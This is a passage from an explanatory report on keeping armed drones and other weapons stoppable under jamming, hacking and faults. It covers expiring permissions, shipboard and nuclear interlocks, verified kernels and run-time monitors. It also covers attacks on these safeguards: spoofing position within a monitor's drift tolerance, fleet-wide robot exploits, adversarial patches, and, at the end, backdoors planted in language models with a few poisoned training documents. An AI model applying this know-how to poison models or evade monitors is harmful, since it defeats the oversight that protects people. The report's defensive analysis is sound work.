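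If a drone keeps firing until it receives a stop command, an enemy can prolong a wrongful attack by jamming that command. If the drone instead needs regular renewals of its permission to fire, jamming them ends the attack when the current permission runs out. To keep the drone firing, the enemy would have to supply valid permissions, which takes stolen keys or control of the ground station.

A shorter permission stops wrongful fire sooner. In the earlier example, 50 drones fired 300 wrongful shots in three minutes. A one-minute permission would limit them to about 100 shots after the last renewal, while a three-minute permission would expire too late to prevent any. But a very short permission would let an enemy disarm the drones with brief bursts of jamming, and ordinary radio trouble might do the same. A military could use both methods, with a stop command to halt the drones at once and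 an expiring permission in case the command doesn't get through.

Who renews the permission also matters. If the ground station renews it automatically, the renewals show that the link works, but not that anyone approves of what the drone is doing. If an operator has to press a button every minute for each of ten drones, pressing it will probably become a habit. And if a false display hides the wrongful attack, even a careful operator will keep renewing the permission.

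The drone can reject an old permission that an enemy has recorded and resent, just as it can reject an old abort command, if its clock is right. An internal clock should drift by far less than a minute during one flight, so the drone doesn't need to accept corrections from satellite signals, which an enemy could fake.

None of this helps if malware in the mission computer overrides the expiry time. Something the malware cannot alter, such as a physical cut-off switch, would have to enforce it.

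### Limits, self-neutralisation and relays

Time and area limits work without a link to the operators. The HARM missile's short flight, for example, limits the harm it can do, however badly its software behaves. A drone's software can also forbid attacks after a certain time or outside a certain area, but the drone must know the time and its position. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukrainian drones can find their position by comparing roads, rivers and other landmarks with stored satellite images. This makes false navigation signals less useful to an enemy. An intruder who altered the stored images before the flight might still make the drone misjudge where the boundary is.

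Self-neutralisation means that a weapon makes itself harmless, for example by disarming its warhead or ditching in an empty field. Some landmines become inert when their batteries run down. A timer can trigger self-neutralisation without a signal, but if operators can also order it by radio, the enemy has a reason to forge the order. A single forged message might destroy a drone, whereas jamming could only stop it from firing for a while.

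The enemy may also capture a neutralised drone. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable, unencrypted object-recognition code in wreckage after a Russian attack. If a drone's code also revealed what it does when it loses contact, the enemy could plan around that. Neutralisation should therefore erase the software and keys as well as disarm the warhead.

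Relays are meant to prevent the loss of contact. Jam-resistant radios have a short range and limited capacity, so Scharre proposes that people in crewed vehicles follow some way behind the drones and approve their targets. The drones could send an image of each target, which needs relatively little capacity.

This short link would probably be harder to jam, but an enemy could attack the crewed vehicle instead. If one vehicle supervised ten drones, destroying it would cut off all ten. If the drones were fail-deadly, the same attack would kill their operators and leave the drones free to choose their own targets.

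The table shows what an enemy could gain by interfering with each kind of signal. The entries for forging and replaying apply only if the enemy has defeated the checks described above.

| Signal | Blocking it | Forging it | Replaying an old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | A wrongful attack continues | The drone stops when its side needs it | An earlier stop halts a later mission |
| Expiring permission | The drone soon has to hold fire | The drone stays armed after operators stop renewing | An expired permission becomes valid again |
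| Time and position signals | The drone may not know whether its limits allow an attack | A friendly road falls inside the permitted area | The clock goes back and the mission lasts longer |
| Order to self-neutralise | The drone remains dangerous | The drone disables or destroys itself | An order meant for one drone disables another |
| Approval through a relay | The drone cannot attack new targets | The drone attacks something nobody approved | A missile goes to a place the enemy has left |

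### Should a military cut the link to keep hackers out?

A military might prefer a drone that flies without a radio link, because hackers could use the link to reach the drone's computer. Scharre objects that malware can still get in during maintenance and that the operators lose any chance of recalling the drone. He thinks cutting the link might make a successful intrusion somewhat less likely but could make its consequences far more severe.

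His point about recall is weaker when an attack also defeats the override, because the operators then cannot recall the drone even if the link works. The link is still valuable, but mainly because it lets operators stop ordinary faults and less thorough attacks.

In the invented example from earlier, about 11 wrongful engagements per 100,000 missions went unstopped with the original override, and attacks caused 10 of them. Suppose the military cuts the link, and this prevents all 10. Nobody can then stop the 100 wrongful engagements that ordinary faults cause, so about nine times as many go unstopped as before.

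Cutting the link would reduce the total only if attacks occurred in more than about 1 in 1,000 missions. If half the attacks came through maintenance or suppliers instead, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 500. An enemy might exceed either rate during a major war, but a military that expected this should probably secure the link or ground the drone.

This calculation assumes that the link usually works. If the enemy already jams it on nearly every mission, the operators can't stop most of the faults, and cutting the link takes away very little control. Scharre says the balance probably favours human control "where possible", but in Ukraine it often isn't possible.

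### Drones that finish an attack under jamming

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, spent six months in a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025. He came away disillusioned, partly because the radio links of ordinary first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, were easy to jam. Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that automatic guidance has since largely solved this problem.

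The usual solution is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone during the last part of its flight. The pilot flies towards a target and marks it on the screen. The software locks onto the target's image and can continue the attack if the link fails. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes add-on modules that do this, usually smaller than a bar of soap.

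A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about a strike on what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without this guidance (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). Ukraine had by then put such systems into thousands of drones. Axe writes that larger fixed-wing drones followed in 2026 and, from the spring, attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

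The drones also did well in an official trial. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (September 2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described a test of guidance systems from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies managed this in at least two of three attempts. The ministry also said successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

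The head of The Fourth Law, which makes one of the guidance modules, claims that its module makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds only 10% to a drone's cost, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*. He is selling the module, and the ministry wants to encourage its use. But pilots, officials and outside observers agree that the guidance works under jamming, so the basic claim is probably right. The figures don't include how often such drones hit the wrong thing.

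A drone that doesn't need to communicate with its operator has no link for jammers to cut, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. It also receives no orders that an enemy could forge. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes a captured Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals and could find targets on its own. Russia's V2U can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h before it strikes without human help, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*. Ukrainian troops can only shoot it down or hide.

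This is strong evidence that drones need some way to finish an attack without a link, but most of it concerns targets that a person has already chosen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* also describes autonomy taking over after a person has picked the target. In Scharre's terms, a drone that continues towards such a target is fail-safe, so the success of terminal guidance is not an argument for fail-deadly weapons.

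The potential damage is also small, because a drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds and has only one warhead. The pilot does give up the chance to change its course at the last moment, a chance the F-15E crew used over Serbia when they saw the church. A reusable drone that carries six missiles and hunts for hours without a link could do far more harm.

The line between finishing an attack and choosing a target is not always clear. Mex says his guidance system is trained to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he sets a mark from two or three kilometres away, the software moves it onto the car. This makes the pilot's job easier, but the software might pick the wrong vehicle if two were close together.

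A drone's behaviour after losing contact matters more the longer it searches alone. An expert interviewed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks operators should guide a drone to the target area before it begins to search. If it had to fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error on the way could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

In one attack that went wrong, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to The Insider, an investigative news site, Russia had reportedly trained its system to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a nearby building. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that operators are believed to have programmed such drones to fly to a given location, where the software picked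 the final target.

A working link might have let an operator steer around the building, but it is less clear that this would have saved anyone, because the operator might have hit the propane tanks instead. The reconstruction also comes largely from Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of Russian drones. It does not suggest that anyone hacked or jammed the drone, but without a link nobody could have corrected even a simple navigation error.

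### Which lost-link behaviours have people documented?

The best-documented behaviour is a drone continuing towards a target after its pilot loses contact. The evidence includes pilots' accounts and video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The video shows the guidance system engaging a target while interference disrupts the signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. Drones without such guidance often fall out of the sky.

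Some drones are also programmed to handle the loss of satellite navigation, which is a separate problem from losing the operator. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks drone that can either return home or fly on through the jammed area until the signal comes back. Flying on is reasonable for a reconnaissance drone, but an armed one would need a rule about whether it may fire on the way.

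The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. A company representative told the BBC that the guns have no automatic firing option because the software might confuse Ukrainian soldiers with Russian soldiers in similar uniforms. A gun that lost contact with its operator presumably could not fire.

At the other extreme, a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report. This was a one-off test, and the drones operated without human control from the start, so enemy jamming didn't make them fully autonomous.

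That switch defines a fail-deadly weapon, and there is no clear public case of it. There is also no clear public case of a drone in Ukraine using a fail-dangerous setting or an expiring permission. Militaries have good reason to keep these settings secret, because an enemy who knew that a drone was fail-deadly would know how it would respond to jamming.

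## Can the means of stopping a weapon be kept apart from the means of firing it?

Engineers can separate the device that blocks a shot from the computer that orders it, and some crewed warships already work this way. It is much harder to give operators information from sensors that the targeting software doesn't also use.

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a small mechanical version of the problem at an American outpost in Afghanistan. A gunner started taking apart a light machine gun without unloading it. When the pistol grip came off, so did the sear, which holds the bolt back until someone pulls the trigger. The bolt slammed forward and fired a round, the recoil loaded the next one, and the gun kept firing because there was no sear to stop it. Someone stopped the gun by breaking the ammunition belt, which worked because the belt did not depend on the trigger or the sear.

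### Keys on warships

Aegis, the combat system on more than 80 US Navy warships, connects a ship's radar to its missiles and has four levels of automation. In the manual setting, people direct each engagement. In the next two, the computer does more to prepare each shot, but a person must still act before a missile launches. In the fourth, called Auto-Special, the computer fires by itself at anything that meets criteria the captain has approved, and the crew can only object.

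The weapons cannot fire unless an officer has put a key into the Fire Inhibit Switch and turned it until its red light turns green. While the light is red, or the key is out, no voltage can reach the weapons, whatever command the computer sends. Crews use this block to test their firing rules safely when they arrive in a new region.

Scharre watched a crew use the key at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia. They switched on Auto-Special against a simulated threat with the key still at red, and nothing happened. When the officer turned the key, the missiles launched within seconds, and the officer immediately turned it back. In another run, the crew pushed a button to destroy their own missile in flight. That abort is probably a weaker safeguard than the key, since it needs a working link and a missile that responds.

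The Mk 41 vertical launcher on many of these ships has similar protection. Schneider (1987) described it in *VLS* while he was technical director of the Navy office responsible for the launcher. The Mk 41 stores its missiles ready to fire, each already connected to its firing circuits, so its designers decided that a missile should receive no power until someone intends to launch it. A key in the ship's combat centre controls relays that physically break the launch circuits. If the crew turn the key back at any point in a launch sequence, the whole system stops launching. Each missile canister also has its own switch, which a person has to set by hand from a walkway inside the launcher.

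The designers required at least three independent interlocks on every function that could set off a missile, including both manual and automatic ones. If the launcher loses both its main and backup connections to the computers that direct it, it makes the affected missiles safe and cuts their power. A drone that held its fire after losing its link would be following the same rule.

A key like this lets the crew cut the power without relying on the combat computer, its software or the ship's network, so malware in any of them could not prevent it. But the crew still rely on the same radar and identification system as the targeting software. They also have to turn the key to green before the ship can defend itself, and in Auto-Special a corrupted computer could fire as soon as they do. Turning the key back would prevent only later shots.

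In 1988, the crew of an Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was flying its normal route and sending a civilian identification signal. The captain gave the order, so a key could not have helped. The same was true of the Gettysburg in 2024. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, commanders saw the danger too late to use it. A spoken warning is a simple way to bring in people who have different information, if there is time for one.

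Physical interlocks can fail too. In 1967, a rocket fired by itself on the deck of the carrier USS Forrestal and started a fire that killed 134 sailors. The crew had already plugged the rocket into the aircraft's firing circuit, and a pin was supposed to keep the two electrically apart. The pin had a long tail to help the crew see and remove it. According to *Integration and Interoperability Fratricide Safety*, from the Navy's engineering command, NAVSEA, investigators found that wind could catch the tail and pull the pin out.

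The Navy is moving from separate combat systems to a single integrated one, with some ships running virtualised versions of Aegis, according to NAVSEA. Virtualisation lets programs that once needed their own computers share hardware. This has practical advantages, but it may also let one intruder reach more of both the fire path and the stop path. A key that physically breaks a circuit therefore becomes more important as the software becomes more integrated.

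### The approval button of C-RAM

The C-RAM gun should not fire until an operator presses the approval button. The operator therefore doesn't have to send a stop command, so an enemy gains nothing by blocking one.

Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because each engagement needs a new approval and one mistake does not automatically lead to a second. This is an advantage over Auto-Special, where a fault could cause several launches before anyone turned the key back.

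But the approval step may share more with the fire path than the Aegis key does. If the button sends a signal to the fire-control computer, which then controls whether the gun fires, malware could act as if someone had pressed it. If the button closes the firing circuit itself, malware could not fire the gun without a real press. Public descriptions of C-RAM do not show which design it uses. In either design, operators rely on the radars that found the target and have only seconds to decide, so an attacker who can put a false rocket on their screens might trick them into pressing the button.

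### Strong links and weak links

Designers of nuclear weapons have probably thought harder than anyone about keeping a weapon from firing. Their first and simplest solution, used in many early American bombs, was to keep the nuclear core outside the bomb and have the crew insert it only when they expected to use the bomb. Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* begins with these "separables". Later weapons came fully assembled, so designers had to build the separation into the weapon itself.

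Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, works from three principles. Isolation keeps the parts needed for a detonation behind barriers that energy cannot cross by accident. Incompatibility means the barriers open only to a kind of energy or information that would not occur by chance. Inoperability means critical parts stop working in an accident before the barriers fail.

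A strong link puts the first two principles into practice. It is a switch or similar mechanism in the barrier that lets no current pass until it receives a particular pattern called the unique signal. Nuclear Weapon Archive, an independent reference site, compares the barrier to a moat and the strong link to its drawbridge. A typical signal consists of 24 events, each of one of two types. A random signal would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of getting all 24 right, and a single wrong event locks the mechanism.

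Sandia National Laboratories' *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992) says the unique signal should communicate an unambiguous intent to detonate and be very unlikely to arise from normal operation or unforeseen accidents. Designers therefore avoid storing the complete pattern in the weapon, where a short circuit might send it. Modern weapons usually have two strong links. One needs a signal that begins with a human decision. The other needs a signal that the weapon generates only after sensing the motion of a real flight to its target, which a bomb in a burning truck would not experience.

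A weak link guards against accidents severe enough to damage the strong link. It is a part the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor, and is built to fail at a lower temperature than the strong link. Engineers place the two close together so that they heat up at a similar rate. In a fire, the weak link should fail first, leaving the weapon unable to detonate even if the strong link melts into a closed position.

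American requirements limit the chance of accidental nuclear detonation to 1 in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and 1 in a million in an accident. Testing can't confirm probabilities this low, because it would take at least a million bombs. Two strong links that each failed in 1 accident in 1,000 would meet the accident requirement, but only if they failed independently. This explains why DOE (2004), a US Department of Energy standard, includes common-mode failure in what nuclear-safety staff should be able to explain when they learn about independence.

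### Permissive action links

Strong links guard against accidents, while a permissive action link, or PAL, guards against people using a weapon without authorization. It is a lock that keeps the weapon from working until someone enters a code, which the crew must receive from higher authority. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops were guarding some of them. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

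The unique signal does not have to be secret, because it protects against accidents such as lightning and fire. A PAL code must be secret because the lock is meant to stop a thief or a disobedient officer who may know how everything else works.

Locks also work only if their users want them to. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Whichever account is right, the temptation to weaken a lock to avoid delay is real, and a crew that expected to fight within minutes might feel it more strongly.

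### What carries over to a drone?

Hall, an analyst for the US Joint Staff, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that a cyber attack could, in the worst case, let an enemy take over an autonomous weapon. He calls for safeguards and fail-safes but does not say what they should be independent of. The nuclear principles are more precise about this, although not all of them suit a drone.

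Isolation carries over well to drones. A drone's missile needs electrical power to leave its rail, so a switch in that wire can block the launch, as the Mk 41's relays do. Independence carries over too if the switch has its own power and controller and, ideally, its own supplier. In Sandia's slides, the people who assess a weapon's safety have separate funding and a separate chain of management from the people who design it. A military could do the same for a drone's stop path, and this would add no weight to the drone.

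Incompatibility would have to be modified to stop an attacker. A distinctive pattern protects a drone from stray voltages and ordinary software faults, but an enemy who had studied a captured drone could send the pattern deliberately. The switch would need a signal that depends on a secret key, as a PAL does. The key must be kept out of the mission computer, because malware there could use it to open the switch.

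Weak links carry over least well because they rely on an accident producing a physical effect such as heat, which malware doesn't produce. A drone could have a part that disables its weapons after a set time or number of shots, but this would limit the damage without detecting the attack.

A PAL, or coded lock, could keep a stolen or hacked drone from firing before its mission began. Once the crew entered the code, the lock would give no protection for the rest of the flight unless each shot required a new code, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous.

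Militaries also use the two kinds of weapon at different rates. No country has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nuclear weapons are usually in their safest state. An army may fire hundreds of missiles and small drones in a day. If a safeguard wrongly blocked 1 shot in 50, troops whose lives depended on the weapon might disconnect the safeguard, while the same fault would make little difference to a weapon that nobody fired.

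### Separating programs on one computer

A wire cut-off adds hardware, so designers may prefer to run the targeting software and the abort software on one computer and prevent them from interfering with each other. The operating system's kernel does this by controlling which memory and devices each program can reach. Ordinary kernels can run to millions of lines of code, and an intruder who finds one serious flaw may gain control of the whole computer.

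The seL4 kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In 2009, its Australian developers completed a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code does exactly what its specification describes. Later proofs showed that a program can change only the data that the system's designers have permitted it to change. The original proof took about 20 person-years, including the time to build the tools. At that rate, proving all 20 million lines of an F-35's software would be impractical, so the idea is to prove only the small part that keeps the other parts separate.

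DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the idea in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme from 2012 to about 2017. Its teams worked first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team, playing the attackers, easily took control of the original aircraft. The engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer around seL4, so that the camera software ran in one compartment and the flight-critical software ran in others.

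The red team then had about six weeks with the new system. The engineers gave them control of the camera's compartment, which real attackers would have had to break into first. The team could crash the camera software, but they could not get out of the compartment, reach the other programs or disrupt the flight. This is far better than the usual result in the official weapon tests described earlier, where testers who gained a foothold often took over the system.

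The proof held only under certain assumptions:

- The processor and other hardware behave as their documentation describes.
- The code that starts the computer is correct, along with a small amount of low-level code that the first proof left out.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are trusted, or other hardware restricts them.
- The designers have given each program the right permissions.
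- The specification describes what people actually want.

The fourth assumption matters most for a weapon. If the designers let the targeting program control the release mechanism without any other check, the kernel will allow malware inside that program to fire the weapon. The kernel also would not stop a false position signal, which arrives through a permitted route. The first proof did not cover timing, so a program might still delay the abort by using the processor heavily, unless the designers limited its share of processor time.

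With this kind of isolation, the firing and stopping paths no longer share memory or much of their software. They still depend on the same processor, power supply and clock, and usually on the same sensors and maintenance channel. An attacker who can replace the kernel during maintenance can remove the separation entirely.

DARPA has since tried to make the method practical for ordinary engineers. Its Cyber Assured Systems Engineering programme developed tools for designing such separations into larger systems, using the avionics of the Chinook helicopter as a test case. A later programme, PROVERS, is meant to help developers without specialist training keep proofs up to date when they change the software. This would be especially useful for weapons, because a proof about one version of the code may not hold after an update. None of these programmes has publicly shown that an operator's abort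 command would still work on an armed drone under a determined attack. The Little Bird tests concerned who controlled the aircraft, and no one tried to make it fire.

### A monitor that can overrule the controller

Run-time assurance is useful when software is too complex to prove safe. The complex software controls the system most of the time, while a small, trusted program checks its commands. If a command would break a rule, the monitor overrides it and switches to a simple backup controller. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described an influential version, called Simplex, in 2001.

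The F-16 fighter has a similar system, although it overrules the pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the ground. If a crash is about to happen and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

A monitor on a drone could be simpler, because it would not need to fly the drone and its backup could be to hold fire. Before each launch, it might check that the target is inside the permitted area, that the mission's time has not run out and that the drone has not fired too many missiles too quickly. Engineers could prove a few hundred lines of such code correct, even if nobody could prove anything useful about the software that recognises targets.

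However, the monitor needs accurate information to make the right decision. If false navigation signals make a road full of friendly trucks appear to lie inside the permitted area, a monitor that uses the same receiver checks the same false position and approves the attack, even though both programs are working correctly. The F-16's system would have the same problem if given a false position, because it would check the wrong piece of ground.

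An inertial navigation unit would help as a second source of position data, because it calculates the drone's position from the drone's own movements and receives no radio signals that an enemy could fake. But even an airliner-quality unit may drift by roughly a nautical mile an hour, and those on small drones are usually much worse. After half an hour, the better unit could be wrong by about 900 metres. The monitor would have to allow that much disagreement between the two sources or keep stopping legitimate attacks. An enemy who knew the limit could shift the drone's position by 800 metres without triggering the monitor. Commanders would therefore need to keep friendly troops at least a kilometre outside the permitted area, and further on longer flights.

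A monitor can check a boundary with simple arithmetic, but to check whether a truck is friendly, it needs its own camera or identification receiver and software to interpret the data. That would make it nearly as complicated as the controller and much harder to prove correct than a monitor that only checks boundaries.

### What a separate stop path costs

Of the drawbacks of a separate cut-off, added weight is the easiest to exaggerate. The strong links for the W76-1 warhead contain parts so small that workers sometimes assemble them with a microscope and tweezers, according to Sandia Lab News (2013). These parts are not cheap, but they show that a mechanical cut-off can be tiny. A second radio, antenna and battery would weigh more, but a drone that carries several missiles could easily lift them. A small first-person-view drone might have to give up some of its explosive or its range to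 carry them. Its makers would probably leave them out, which is reasonable for a drone with one warhead and a flight of a few minutes.

The delay may also be smaller than it seems. In the Aegis demonstration, the crew found a target, prepared the shot by hand, turned the key and fired in under a minute. In Auto-Special, turning the key took almost no time. Most of the delay comes from people deciding whether to turn it. A ship facing one or two missiles can tolerate this delay, but one facing a large salvo may have to leave the key at green, and the cut-off then gives no protection until someone uses it again.

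Interlocks normally work in series, so any one of them can block a shot, and their false stops add up. If three interlocks each wrongly block 1 shot in 100, the weapon fails to fire about 3 times in 100. Adding interlocks therefore makes a wrongful shot less likely but a failed defence more likely. The designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system faced a similar conflict and ranked staying out of the pilot's way above preventing crashes, because they expected pilots to switch off a system that interfered too often. Soldiers would probably disable an irritating interlock too, as someone at the Saudi plant did by leaving the safety controllers' key in the wrong position.

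Separation can also make a weapon harder to test. Older launchers let a crew load a dummy missile every day and check the whole system. Schneider explains that the Mk 41 does not allow this because its missiles must not receive power until someone intends to launch them. The crew have to rely on the launcher's built-in tests, which he admits is "not an easy request to make". They also cannot connect a missile simulator while any live missile is in the launcher, because the launcher cannot tell the two apart. A drone's cut-off would be hard to test for a similar reason. The surest test is to order a release and check that the cut-off blocks it, but this is too dangerous to try with a live missile over friendly troops.

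Finally, a separate stop path gives the enemy something else to attack. If a second radio can disarm every drone in a fleet, an enemy who steals its key can disarm them during a battle. Designers can limit the harm by building the device so that it can only withhold power. An enemy who took it over could then stop the drones from firing but could not make them fire. As with jamming, losing the ability to fire matters much less for a drone hunting trucks than for one defending a base against missiles.

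### Separating the two paths in the drone

In the opening example, malware in the main computer made the drone fire on friendly trucks and ignore the abort command. The table shows how much each separation would help if it were the only one engineers added. The cut-off is a switch in the missiles' power line with its own radio, key and battery.

| Separation | Malware in the targeting program only | Malware in control of the whole computer | Operator deceived by a false picture |
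|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off switch | Operator can stop further shots | Operator can stop further shots | Switch works, but nobody uses it |
| Cut-off switch that needs approval for each shot | Drone cannot fire without approval | Drone cannot fire without approval | Operator may approve an attack on friendly trucks |
| Verified kernel | Abort still works | No protection | Nobody sends the abort |
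| Monitor on the same computer | Blocks shots outside the permitted area | No protection | Blocks shots outside the area, if its position data are right |

The cut-off switch is the only one of these that defeats the attack in the example. The main computer must be able to read the switch's position but not change it. Because a jammer might block the second radio too, the switch should stay open, with no power reaching the missiles, unless it keeps receiving the expiring permissions described earlier. Different people should load the switch's key and the mission software, using different equipment, because one infected maintenance laptop could otherwise corrupt both.

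The switch cannot stop a missile that has already been launched. If the drone fires every 30 seconds and the operator needs 45 seconds to recognise the mistake and react, the drone will have launched two missiles by then. Requiring approval for each shot would prevent even the first launch, but the drone would no longer be a supervised weapon, and it would lose the speed that probably led the military to choose that kind of weapon.

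The operator's video feed remains the weakest part. It comes from the drone's camera through the main computer, so the malware could show an empty road while the drone attacked the convoy. A second camera wired to the second radio would solve much of this problem, but video needs a far better link than a stop command does. A cheaper option is a sensor on each missile rail that reports through the second radio when a missile leaves. It could not show the target, but an operator who saw an empty road and learned that the drone had just fired would have good reason to cut the power.

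## Does one flaw defeat a whole fleet, and does variety help?

One flaw can defeat every weapon that shares the same software, keys or recognition model. Variety can keep part of a fleet working, but it protects less than people tend to expect because separately built software often fails on the same difficult cases.

Scharre thinks armies get some protection from mass failure because people differ from one another. One soldier may mistake a friendly truck for an enemy one, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Identical drones would all make that mistake whenever they met the same kind of truck in the same conditions.

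He is right about the machines but may overestimate how much the operators' judgments would differ. Soldiers with the same training who look at the same screen are less likely to disagree. The operator who approved the shot at the Tornado in 2003 relied on a wrong label from the software, and many others probably would have too. Having fifty operators protects a fleet only if they can see information other than the software's conclusions.

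### How a flaw spreads

Eckersley applies the same reasoning to hacking. Because weapons of one type share code, someone who can seize one drone may be able to seize them all.

The best public demonstration involves civilian two- and four-legged robots from Unitree, a Chinese company. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robots' Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker within range could take complete control of a robot, which could then find and infect other Unitree robots nearby without human help.

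The flaw reached so many robots because they had so much in common. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that every unit of one humanoid model had the same encryption keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot had them for all the others. Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot a unique key, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026).

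All Unitree models also run firmware (built-in software) from a single codebase, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute. An owner who mixed humanoids and robot dogs would therefore still have depended on that one codebase.

Updates normally repair such flaws, but Andreas Makris, one of the researchers, warned that an attacker could secretly stop a robot from accepting new firmware. Unitree said on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes. However, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from the security research group AHA!, reports that recent updates had not closed this flaw as of 7 October.

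Attackers could also get in through updates. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that outsiders can alter Unitree's update files and the robots will still accept them as genuine. Nobody had publicly shown how to install such a file without the owner's knowledge.

Another flaw became public in August 2026. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme took over a Unitree humanoid by radio and showed that it could attack other robots nearby. Laflamme says an attacker who controls the robot could also disable its collision detection and other safety checks that should stop it from hurting someone. He tested the attack on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread.

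Military drones should be better protected, and they have little reason to accept Bluetooth connections. But drones in a swarm need some radio link to each other, and that link might carry an infection for kilometres.

Many drones also run civilian autopilot software. Ukraine used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot nearly 20 years old, in its June 2025 attack on Russian bombers, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. PX4 is another common autopilot, and CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) lists the defence industry among its users. CISA warns that someone with access to PX4's command link could run commands without authentication.

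MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), the official record of this flaw, lists turning on message signing, a form of authentication, as the remedy. ArduPilot uses the same command protocol, so a military that flew both autopilots for variety would have to turn on signing in both.

### Markings that fool a recognition model

Recognition software usually learns from thousands of labelled images instead of following rules a person wrote. An attacker can exploit what it has learned without breaking into anything, by computing a pattern that changes the model's scores and putting a printed copy in the camera's view.

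Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used such patterns to hide cars from the aerial detector YOLOv3. They knew everything about the detector, so they could repeatedly adjust each pattern to lower the detector's confidence score. In edited images, strips around the car worked best, cutting the score by about 86% on average. When the patterns were printed and tested outdoors, a roof panel about 1.2 metres long worked better than the strips, cutting the score by 66% to 80%.

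*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports much less success. The researchers designed roof decals against two models and tried them mostly on others. On the four detectors tested, the decal patterns never beat a control pattern of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points. Printed decals had no detectable effect, but the test wasn't sensitive enough to rule one out. The true success rate could have been as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% found in simulation.

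These results probably differ partly because some attackers knew the target model better than others. An enemy could get that knowledge by capturing a drone. If the whole fleet uses one model, a single wreck exposes the model in every drone. Investigators have already found readable recognition code in the wreckage of a Russian drone.

Neither experiment came close to causing an unintended engagement. Both hid vehicles from the software, which mostly protects the enemy, although failing to detect a civilian car beside a real target could lead to unacceptable collateral damage. To make a drone attack a friendly truck, an enemy would need a pattern that makes the truck look hostile and a way to put it on the truck. The pattern would also have to work through dust and camouflage nets, and from whatever height the drone was flying.

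### Triggers planted in training data

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can plant a backdoor that makes the model malfunction only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular symbol. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, and every drone that uses the model has the backdoor.

*A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (2025), a study by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much data an attacker would need to poison a language model. The researchers trained models of four sizes and hid documents in the training data that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

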